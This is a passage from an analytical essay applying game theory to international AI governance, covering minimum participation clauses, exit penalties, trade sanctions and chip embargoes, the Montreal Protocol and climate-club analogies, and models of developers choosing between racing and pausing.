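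Weikard and colleagues find that requiring full participation would be efficient. Identical players who did not know which of them would be left out would also choose this rule, since their average payoff is 50 under full participation and 45.5 under a threshold of nine. Actual negotiators know more about their likely position. For *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, Kesternich (2016) surveyed delegates to the climate negotiations. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred thresholds low enough for the treaty to start without them.

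If an agreement needs every government to take part, any of them can veto it, including one that wants no agreement or hopes to be paid to sign.

The usual minimum-membership clause applies only to a treaty's entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because membership later falls below that minimum, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Drafters who want one exit to end the agreement must therefore add a second clause saying so. The nine remaining players could then sign a new treaty and get 41.5 each. The second clause helps because the agreement ends by default and a replacement takes time to negotiate, but the remaining players would still want one.

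### Players that expect further exits

A member considering leaving an agreement could forecast which others would follow it, rather than assume that everyone else will stay or that everyone else will leave. Grabisch and colleagues credit this idea to a 2006 paper by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. Its players are farsighted, meaning that a member works out who would leave after it and compares its present payoff with what it would get once the exits had stopped.

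The calculation starts with the smallest agreement that lasts, which has three members in the ten-player example, and works upwards. If a member leaves an agreement of four, the other three stay. The leaver gets 15.5 instead of 14, so an agreement of four is unstable. If a member leaves an agreement of five, the remaining agreement of four is unstable, so another member leaves too. The first leaver would then get 15.5 instead of the 17.5 it gets as a member, so no member leaves.

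| Members, k | Payoff from staying, M(k) | Size after all exits | Payoff from leaving | A member will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 15.5 | leave |
| 5 | 17.5 | 3 | 15.5 | stay |
| 6 | 22 | 5 | 29.5 | leave |
| 7 | 27.5 | 5 | 29.5 | leave |
| 8 | 34 | 5 | 29.5 | stay |
| 9 | 41.5 | 8 | 65.5 | leave |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 65.5 | leave |

The stable sizes are three, five and eight. An agreement of five raises the total payoff of the ten players to 235, and an agreement of eight raises it to 403. The agreement of eight achieves 76 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent for an agreement of three.

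In general, if s is the largest stable size below k, an agreement of k members is stable when M(k) ≥ O(s). With the baseline payoffs this becomes

k²/2 − k ≥ s² − s − 1/2

The stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 26 and so on, regardless of the number of players. A full agreement lasts only if the number of players is in this series. For example, a full agreement among twelve players would last, but one among eleven would shrink to eight. Still, the largest stable agreement always includes roughly 70 percent of the players or more.

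Foresight may also help an agreement to grow. If three outsiders joined a five-member agreement together, each would get 34 instead of 29.5. None would join if it expected to remain the only newcomer, so the three would have to coordinate. Ecchia and Mariotti found in 1998 that larger agreements are more likely among farsighted countries, according to Osmani and Tol (2006) in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*.

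The forecast is plausible because members of an unstable agreement have a reason to leave first. When an agreement shrinks from seven members to five, the two that leave get 29.5 each and the five that stay get 17.5 each. But the forecast leaves out the payoffs players receive before the agreement shrinks. A player that leaves an agreement of eight gets 51.5 for as long as the other seven stay, compared with 34 as a member. If the others take years to follow, the temporary gain may outweigh the later loss. In AI development, a few months might be enough to secure a lead. De Zeeuw (2008) extended the farsighted model to pollution that accumulates over time, which is one way to study such delays.

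### A price for leaving

Members could penalize the first exit instead of relying on a chain of exits to deter it. Grabisch and colleagues model four countries, one of which suffers no harm from pollution. Countries join or leave one at a time, and a country with more to gain is more likely to move. Without a penalty for leaving, every sequence ends in an agreement between two of the three vulnerable countries. The researchers then add a penalty, which could be a payment or damage to the country's reputation. If it is at least 1.424, no country wants to leave any agreement, and a full agreement can last. This threshold is the unharmed country's gain from leaving the full agreement, since it gets 3.076 inside and 4.5 outside.

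The larger agreement remains unlikely, however. The process still ends with two members about 81 percent of the time. Members stay because they would lose by leaving, but this gives outsiders no reason to join. A full agreement forms only when the unharmed country moves first, and it has a motive to do so only because the model sets all payoffs to zero until some country moves.

In the ten-player example too, an exit cost can keep members in without drawing others in. An exit cost of 4 is enough to hold five members together, and a full agreement needs one of 31.5, or 63 percent of what each member gets. But if only three players have joined, no exit cost will persuade a fourth to join, because that player is still better off outside. A high exit cost might even discourage governments from joining, since Finke expected an exit clause to attract those that might change their minds about AI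 risk.

### Several agreements at once

If a single large agreement cannot last, several small ones might. Each must pass the usual stability tests, and no member must be able to gain by switching from one agreement to another. Osmani and Tol adapt Barrett's model to allow two agreements. They find that two do far better than one when there are few countries and environmental damage is high, but that a second agreement adds little when there are many countries. A VoxEU column explains this by supposing that the agreements form one after the other. When there are many countries, only a handful join the first agreement, so almost as many remain as before, and again only a handful will cooperate. When there are few countries, the second agreement includes a large share of those that remain.

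In the ten-player example, three agreements of three members each are stable, with one player outside. Each member gets 23.5, compared with 11.5 when there is only one such agreement, and the total payoff rises from 143 to 239. If two of the three agreements merged, their members would get 28 each. Chander and Tulkens ask why separate groups would not merge when all of them could gain. In this example, they would not merge because an agreement of six would not last unless its members expected one exit to lead to others.

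An American-led and a Chinese-led bloc might therefore do more for shared safety research than one small agreement would. They would be less suited to limiting the speed of AI development, because each could enforce a standard on its own members and still race the other. The pressure to keep up might then lead both to weaken the standard.

### A clause that requires the United States and China

An AI agreement could take effect only if both the United States and China joined, and end if either left. In the ten-player example, two players named in such a clause would stay in any agreement of two or more members, because leaving would end the agreement and reduce their payoff to 9.5. The other eight could leave without ending it, and in the baseline model they would do so until only one of them remained with the two named players. That might be enough if the two countries trained nearly all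 of the most capable models, but keeping a broader membership would require something besides the clause.

The United States and China can probably threaten to resume racing more credibly than a large group of countries can threaten to resume polluting. Once China had overtaken the United States, American restraint would probably do little for safety, and it would put the United States at a growing commercial and military disadvantage. The United States would therefore want to resume racing whether or not it had threatened to. The same applies to China if the United States left. Fudenberg and Koh use a similar threat to sustain restraint between two firms.

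A credible threat to restart development deters only a country that prefers the agreement to a race. A government loses little from a rival's restart if it expects to win the race or can get far ahead before the rival notices. Rapid detection and the ability to restart quickly therefore matter. Idle data centres and intact research teams would make a country's ability to restart more convincing, but would also make it easier for that country to break the agreement first.

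Members' fear of a race weakens their threat to end the agreement if one of them leaves. In the earlier example, nine players who value next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's would ordinarily wait for the tenth. But if a year without an agreement had more than about a 14 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that left everyone with nothing, and an agreement among the nine would avoid this, they would do better to go ahead without the tenth. For two players waiting for a third, the threshold is about 33 percent. Members known to be terrified of a race will find it hard to convince anyone that they would restart one over a single exit, unless the exit had already restarted it.

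### Company pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can promise to test its models or slow down for as long as its rivals do the same. A set of such pledges works like a minimum participation clause without a treaty. Each company's threat to stop if a rival does is believable, because a company that restrains itself alone loses customers and would want to stop anyway. But if every pledge takes effect only after the others have, none ever will, so the companies need a common starting date.

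Conditional pledges also have to specify which rivals count. If any developer's refusal releases all the others, one small laboratory can end the arrangement, but if only the leading companies count, the rest can free-ride and perhaps catch up. Outsiders also cannot easily see how a company trains its models, so a developer that wants out of its pledge can claim that a competitor has broken its own.

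Even without bad faith, pledges that all depend on one another are fragile. Suppose ten companies take part and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of dropping its pledge for reasons such as new management or financial trouble. If one withdrawal releases everyone, the pledges have a 60 percent chance of surviving the first year and an 8 percent chance of surviving five years. If the companies agree to tolerate two withdrawals, the chance of surviving the first year rises to 99 percent. But then any one of the ten can withdraw and expect the others to continue. In the baseline model, two would do so deliberately, and one more withdrawal would then release the remaining eight.

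## The view that outsiders must lose something

Members of a large agreement are reluctant to dissolve it when one member leaves, because they would lose most of its benefits themselves. They may be more willing to hurt that member in a way that does little harm to themselves, such as refusing to trade with it. On the third view, large agreements depend on such measures. A safer world benefits outsiders as much as members, so a large number of players will join only if membership also brings something that outsiders cannot have.

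Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, distinguishes internal from external penalties. A penalty is internal if players respond to free-riding by cutting their own effort, because this uses only the payoffs of the original game. An external penalty uses another relationship, usually trade, to change what a player gets by staying out. Nordhaus compares an agreement with external penalties to a club, whose members pay dues because they cannot otherwise use its facilities.

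### How large the penalty has to be

A fixed penalty on every outsider keeps k members from leaving if it is at least as large as a member's gain from leaving. That gain is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, or 31.5 when all ten players are members. Unlike a penalty only on members that leave, a penalty on every outsider also gives players that never joined a reason to join.

Two members can hardly hurt an outsider as much as nine can, however. Suppose instead that each member imposes a loss of t on each outsider. A player that leaves an agreement of k members then faces k − 1 of these penalties, so it stays if

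(k − 1)(k − 3)/2 ≤ t(k − 1)

Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives

k ≤ 2t + 3

Without a penalty, the limit is three members, as before, and each increase of 0.5 in t adds one member. All ten players stay if t is 3.5, since a player that left would suffer nine penalties of 3.5, or 31.5 in total. The table shows an outsider's choice at that value of t.

| Members, k | Outsider's payoff before penalties | Total penalty | Outsider's payoff after penalties | Payoff from joining | Gain from joining |
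|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| 7 | 51.5 | 24.5 | 27 | 34 | 7 |
| 9 | 81.5 | 31.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When the penalty t is 3.5, each new member adds 3.5 to the loss of every player still outside, so the agreement keeps growing once it starts. Even a single member that penalised everyone else would give a second player a reason to join, and the others would gain by following until only one remained outside. That last player is indifferent when t is exactly 3.5, so a slightly larger penalty is needed to ensure that it joins. When t is 1, growth stops at five members.

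### When penalties also hurt the members

*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that the threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation, but the threat must be credible and accompanied by a minimum participation clause so that governments coordinate. If the threat works, every country joins and none restricts trade.

The ten-player example shows why the clause matters. Suppose t is still 3.5, but each member also loses 2 for every outsider it stops trading with. In an agreement of three, each member loses 14 by sanctioning seven outsiders and ends up with −2.5. It would get 4.5 by leaving, so the agreement collapses. In an agreement of six, with only four outsiders to sanction, each member ends up with 14 and would get 12 by leaving, so it stays. The other four players gain by joining. If the agreement and its sanctions start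 only once six players have joined, it can therefore grow to ten, leaving no outsiders to sanction.

The threat to restrict trade is harder to make credible. If four players refuse to join anyway, the six members could each save 8 by trading with them as usual. An outsider that expects the members to give in will not be deterred. The threat to dissolve an agreement has the same weakness on a larger scale.

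### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals combined trade sanctions with a minimum participation clause. Governments adopted it in September 1987, but it could not take effect until at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* bars members from importing the controlled chemicals, or regulated products, from countries outside the agreement, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. A later amendment also banned exports of the chemicals to outsiders, so a country without factories of its own risked losing its supply. An outsider could escape the restrictions by submitting data to show that it met the Protocol's limits, which means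 the restrictions were aimed at free-riding rather than at the mere failure to join.

According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the first signatories included the United States and the Soviet Union but few developing countries. An OECD review called the trade restrictions novel and counted 163 ratifications. The World Trade Organization dates universal ratification to 2009, and the Protocol now has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union).

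The formula would predict this growth. Barrett (1999) treats ozone protection as a problem that, in its basic form, resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Trade restrictions change those incentives. A country loses little by staying out while most of its trading partners are also outside, but each partner that joins closes another market to it.

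It is hard to say how much of the growth in membership the restrictions caused. Most of the late joiners were developing countries, and the Protocol also gave developing countries funding and extra time to comply. As Barrett pointed out, industrial countries had good reason to ban the chemicals even without a treaty. Counting how often members used the sanctions doesn't help either, because members never have to carry out a threat that succeeds completely.

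### Tariffs in a climate club

Nordhaus's solution to the credibility problem is a penalty that benefits the members that impose it. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. A small tariff usually leaves the importing country better off, partly because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. He rejects the more common proposal to tax imports by their carbon content because it affects too little trade. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

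He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, using data for 2011. He combined four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent and searched for stable groups under each combination. His test is stricter than internal and external stability because it requires that no set of regions can gain by joining or leaving together. Without a tariff, no region joined, not even the two or three that the baseline model would allow.

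| Carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Cut in emissions if every region joined | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9 percent | all regions join at a tariff of about 2 percent |
| $25 | 18 percent | all regions join at a tariff of about 2 percent |
| $50 | 36 percent | a 5 percent tariff secures over 90 percent of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72 percent | some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

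In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join the other high-income countries in a club with a $25 carbon price. It is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is a 4 percent tariff. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it would collect from the remaining outsiders.

Nordhaus also simulated the Kyoto Protocol, which had no such tariff, starting from its original group of countries with binding targets. Every run ended with no cooperation. All regions, including those that would not join, preferred a club with tariffs and a modest carbon price to no club. An outsider in the ten-player example is also better off with a five-member agreement than with none, getting 12 after penalties instead of 9.5.

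The failure at $100 is probably the most important result for AI. A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive, but the loss from a given tariff stays the same. At some tariff rates, so many regions left that the world's average carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. In the baseline model, too, doubling the value of each unit of safety effort quadruples the gain from leaving. A t of 3.5 then keeps only four members instead of ten, and t has to rise to 14 to bring back the other six. If governments came to see AI as more dangerous, an agreement held together by trade penalties could therefore shrink unless the penalties rose too.

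A rule that developers test their models before release may cost so little that a modest penalty would keep governments in the agreement. A halt to frontier development is much closer to the $100 case, because a government that stays out may expect economic or military gains far larger than its trade losses. Nordhaus also left out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage becomes unlimited, and noted that they would raise different problems for an agreement.

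### Excluding outsiders from AI markets and chips

The closest AI equivalent of a climate club is the "jurisdictional certification" that Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organization would certify states, rather than individual companies, for meeting international standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The European Union's AI Act already does something similar by barring noncompliant AI systems from the EU's internal market. If the United States and China adopted such a rule, other countries would have a strong reason to seek certification.

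Market exclusion works best against a country that wants to sell AI products abroad. A government building AI for its own army or intelligence services loses much less. The proposal also requires licences for training above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve unlicensed companies. That would affect even a developer with nothing to export, if it depends on rented chips.

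Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development pauses only if the AI safety institutes find an unacceptable risk. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Their review cites Hoffman and co-authors, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues also suspect that governments will support a treaty only after AI has done concrete harm, and therefore want companies to report incidents.

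*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a team led by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies more heavily on exclusion. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose economic sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means.

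Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by the United States and China, whether out of concern about AI, for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure. They consider global reach essential because a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years if only those two countries stopped. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

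A tariff in a climate agreement makes outsiders poorer but does not reduce their emissions, whereas a chip embargo also makes it harder for outsiders to train a dangerous model. Members might therefore maintain an embargo for their own safety even if it persuaded nobody to join, which makes the threat of an embargo more credible.

### Rewarding members instead

A reward that only members receive affects the decision to join in the same way as an equal penalty on outsiders. If each member gives every other member something worth 3.5, all ten players stay. But a penalty that gets everyone to join is never imposed, while the reward must be provided in every round, at 31.5 for each of ten members, or 315 in total. Identical members cannot fund this among themselves, because each would contribute as much as it received. The reward therefore has to be worth more to the recipient than the giver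 loses by providing it. Knowledge is the obvious candidate because the giver keeps it.

Scholefield and colleagues describe several plans of this kind. In one, members pool money and talent in a joint research institute. Another is benefit sharing, which gives AI technology and resources to states that are not at the frontier, and which might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. Reserving safety knowledge for members would be unwise, though, because a developer without it would endanger everyone.

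In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an exchange of technology for restraint between two states. In each round, a state can fund research that may produce an AI advance. Any advance may be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the agreement, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

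The agreement benefits the leader because nobody can overtake it. The other state receives a steady supply of technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. But the agreement often works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the second state must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When the penalty for losing the race is reduced, the agreement fails at every gap, because the leader no longer minds racing.

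Sharing technology can work when paying the second state in cash would fail. A state that takes cash and does no research falls further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader can stop paying. If the second state can foresee this, it will refuse the deal. Shared technology preserves its ability to resume the race. Stafford and Trager also find that the exchange can work without full verification, for example when the leader cannot tell whether the other state is secretly doing research.

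Supporters of this view cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The original American and Soviet draft only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons, and many states without them objected to giving up the option for nothing. The final text of 1968 promised these states help with civilian nuclear technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most of the main suppliers gave such help only to states that had joined non-proliferation agreements, which made it a benefit that outsiders could not get. The evidence on the effects of this help is mixed, since some studies find that states receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

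The exchange is seriously limited as a safety agreement because the leader keeps working towards transformative AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, removing the leader's nearest rival would help only if the leader then slowed down. Stafford and Trager suggest that weaker competition might allow the leader to slow down, but their agreement does not require it.

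### Retaliation and powerful outsiders

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He proposes amending trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a powerful country might ignore such a law. Retaliation also makes membership less beneficial, just as sanctions do when they hurt the country imposing them. In the earlier example, where each outsider lowers every member's payoff by 2, small agreements collapse because they face many outsiders, but large ones can survive. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* reports a similar pattern, in which sanctions enlarge coalitions that are already large, while retaliation can break up small ones. A minimum participation clause helps here too, because the penalties start only when few outsiders are left to retaliate.

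Sanctions may also weaken the threat to end an agreement. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* argues that they can impede cooperation because they make it easier for a country to act alone. A government that can protect its companies from unregulated competitors may keep its own rules whatever others do, so other countries have less reason to fear that it will drop those rules if they don't join. Sanctions may harm trade cooperation too. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, shows that linking trade to environmental policy can strengthen cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Nordhaus himself warns that a club that uses trade sanctions should go ahead only if its benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

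The largest powers are the hardest to exclude. Across all of Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent of cases, the United States in 70 percent and China in 63 percent. Those figures depend on his assumption about retaliation. They are probably too optimistic for AI, because American companies design most of the leading chips and many countries rely on American models, so other countries would find it hard to cut off their main supplier.

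Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with both the United States and China, but the threat of exclusion by smaller members is then unlikely to keep either country in. To stay, each would have to fear that the other would resume racing if it left. In some proposals, middle powers start a coalition without either country and put pressure on both. If all ten players in the example were equal, eight members could do this, because a ninth would gain 4 by joining. Middle powers have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. But the United States and China could retaliate with far more than the 3.5 that each member imposes in the example, so the coalition would probably have to agree in advance how to share the losses.

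### Outsiders that make their own chips

An embargo gives outsiders a reason to make the restricted goods themselves. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Huawei and other Chinese companies expanded their production of AI chips. As an outsider becomes more self-sufficient, it loses less by staying out. If t falls from 3.5 to 1.5 in the ten-player example, the largest stable agreement shrinks from ten members to six.

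Better algorithms would weaken the embargo even if outsiders made no chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms for this reason, but the agreement cannot bind researchers in countries that have not joined.

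Supporters of an embargo would respond to domestic chip-making by withholding the manufacturing equipment as well. The supply chain is concentrated enough for this to cause a long delay, though it becomes less effective as outsiders learn to make the equipment too. Members could also promise to end the embargo as soon as a country joins. The American controls offer China no such exchange, so its companies have a strong reason to invest in replacements. A country that could regain access by accepting a safety standard would have less reason to spend years building its own industry, but only if it trusted the members not to cut it off again over another dispute.

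## The view that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

A tariff or chip embargo penalizes staying outside an agreement. The danger from AI might discourage it without any sanctions, since a developer that races can be harmed by its own system. In the baseline model, greater danger increases members' effort but attracts no new members. This view considers a different kind of danger, in which one developer's decision to race can expose everyone, including itself, to a disaster worse than losing the race. Restraint may then be in a developer's own interest, provided it expects the others to hold back too.

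### From a race to the bottom to a coordination game

Early work on AI races was pessimistic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. It finds that a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know more about each other's progress. But a disaster in this model is never worse than total defeat by a rival, so a team facing total defeat has little reason to be careful.

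*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is a "shared downside", meaning that all of them lose heavily if none cooperates. The others are trust, large gains from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small gain for one that exploits the rest.

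An invented example shows how a shared downside can change developers' incentives. Two developers each get 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if one or both race, each also faces an expected loss of L from a possible disaster.

| A developer's payoff | The other restrains itself | The other races |
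|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −L |
| Race | 4 − L | 1 − L |

If L is greater than 1, the developers are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Each restrains itself if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1/L, which is 50 percent when L is 2 and 10 percent when L is 10. Greater danger therefore reduces the trust they need. But no value of L makes restraint worthwhile against a rival that is certain to race, because the rival's racing risks disaster anyway.

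Askell and colleagues consider this kind of game easier to solve than one in which racing is always better, because any change in payoffs or trust that solves the harder game also solves the easier one.

With more than two players, it also matters how many have to cooperate. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models a group that risks losing part of what it has if too few members follow a safety norm. Suppose at least five of ten players need to follow the norm, each follower gives up 0.1, and each player's expected loss is 0.5 if too few follow it. When exactly five follow it, none of them wants to stop, because a player who stopped would save 0.1 but lose an expected 0.5. The other five free-ride. But when nobody follows the norm, nobody wants to be the first, because a single follower would give up 0.1 without reducing the risk.

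LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population in which players tend to copy those who are doing better. Cooperation spreads most easily when groups are small, players give up little by cooperating, and only a small share of them needs to cooperate. In a large group, one player's choice rarely decides whether enough players cooperate. The danger that players perceive, which may differ from the real danger, pushes them toward cooperation. A small chance of a great loss has the same effect as a large chance of a small loss if the expected loss is equal.

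### When two states would both pause

Roussel and colleagues apply this reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, in a preprint that had not gone through peer review when it appeared in May 2026. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, is 0 if losing safely is as good as winning and 1 if the winner takes everything.
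- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad a disaster is for both states. A safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is higher when a lead in capability does less to settle who wins.

A state that pauses can still win, but it gives up some speed for full safety. The model's "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to a permanent ban. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states. The researchers chose this figure after looking at expert surveys. Median estimates of the risk of extinction are often around 5 percent, but in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that severe. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on opinions, because nobody can measure the risk.

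For two equally capable states, the appendix's formulas reduce to two conditions. With B = 0.15/σ, a state pauses in response to a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))/0.3 − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)/0.3 − 1

The table applies them to the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
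|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, a situation the researchers call Preemption. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. If C is between those values, the states are in Trust, the coordination game, in which both prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone. A fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. The frontrunner is confident enough of winning to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

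Pausing becomes attractive at a lower C when the winner gains less or when extra speed has less effect on who wins. Unlike in the two-developer example, a state can also rationally pause while its rival races, because only the winner's system can cause a disaster here. A careful state still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody loses control.

The researchers argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the AI safety institutes governments have founded since. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because a government can fund an institute while believing that losing to a rival would be worse than a 15 percent risk of disaster.

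### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

A model with a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out developers' ability to slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in a model they published in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". Their model has two firms, each of which can at any moment set its speed anywhere from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

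Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. As long as neither firm's capability exceeds this moving safety threshold, there is no risk. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate

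e^(αA − βA′)

In the model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the only reasons to hold back are the danger and the rival's response.

The two most important strategies are racing and pacing. Firms that race always go at full speed, while firms that pace advance together along the safety threshold at speed g. A pacing firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because the risk depends only on the leader. The leader waits, though it may first race a little further if it is already beyond the threshold.

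The firms' choices depend on the effective hazard, which the paper defines as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may vary over time. The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
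- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when both race instead of pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm prefers a joint race to joint restraint. The upper cutoff is larger because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses the full benefit of its own progress, α, and is still hurt by the rival's progress.

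With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, the other firm is 0.1 behind, and both firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The leader can race at once or pace until its rival catches up. The table shows the value of each choice per unit of the leader's initial profit.

| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows down, then both pace | Leader slows down, then both race |
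|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

The middle row, with a hazard of 0.9, is Fudenberg and Koh's own example. Against a rival that always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Slowing down gives it a short period of safety, but it loses its lead and the race then goes ahead anyway. The same slowdown would be worth 0.370 if the rival paced after catching up. A firm may therefore race because it expects its rival to race, even though both would be better off pacing. At a hazard of 0.3, the leader races whatever it expects its rival to do. At 1.2, it does better to slow down at least briefly, even against a rival that always races.

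These cutoffs are hard to meet in a fast-growing market. If racing together would double both firms' profits each year compared with pacing, pacing is an equilibrium only if racing carries at least a 50 percent chance of disaster each year. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to others, they would pace at a lower hazard.

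### Threats, safety progress and patience

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Under a grim trigger strategy, both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, after which both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to a joint race at every level of capability they will reach. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms tied at the safety threshold each get 0.4 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so neither wants to set off the race. The threat is credible because racing is each firm's best reply once the other races.

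Barrett's objection to harsh punishments applies here too. After a brief violation, both firms could do better by pausing until safety caught up and then pacing again, so they would be tempted to call off the race. The pacing strategy in the main theorem avoids this problem because a firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, and neither firm has to punish the other. Both approaches require each firm to see the other's progress, and pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

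Faster safety progress helps by lowering both cutoffs and letting firms earn more while pacing. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.9, which used to permit both outcomes, now rules out permanent racing as an equilibrium. Safety progress also makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive, but the proof shows that this effect never outweighs the others. Even so, when risk grows in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to matching the speed of a race.

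Patience matters only if the danger increases as the race goes on. Patient firms then give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages, which makes racing less attractive. If the danger jumps at the threshold and then stays constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

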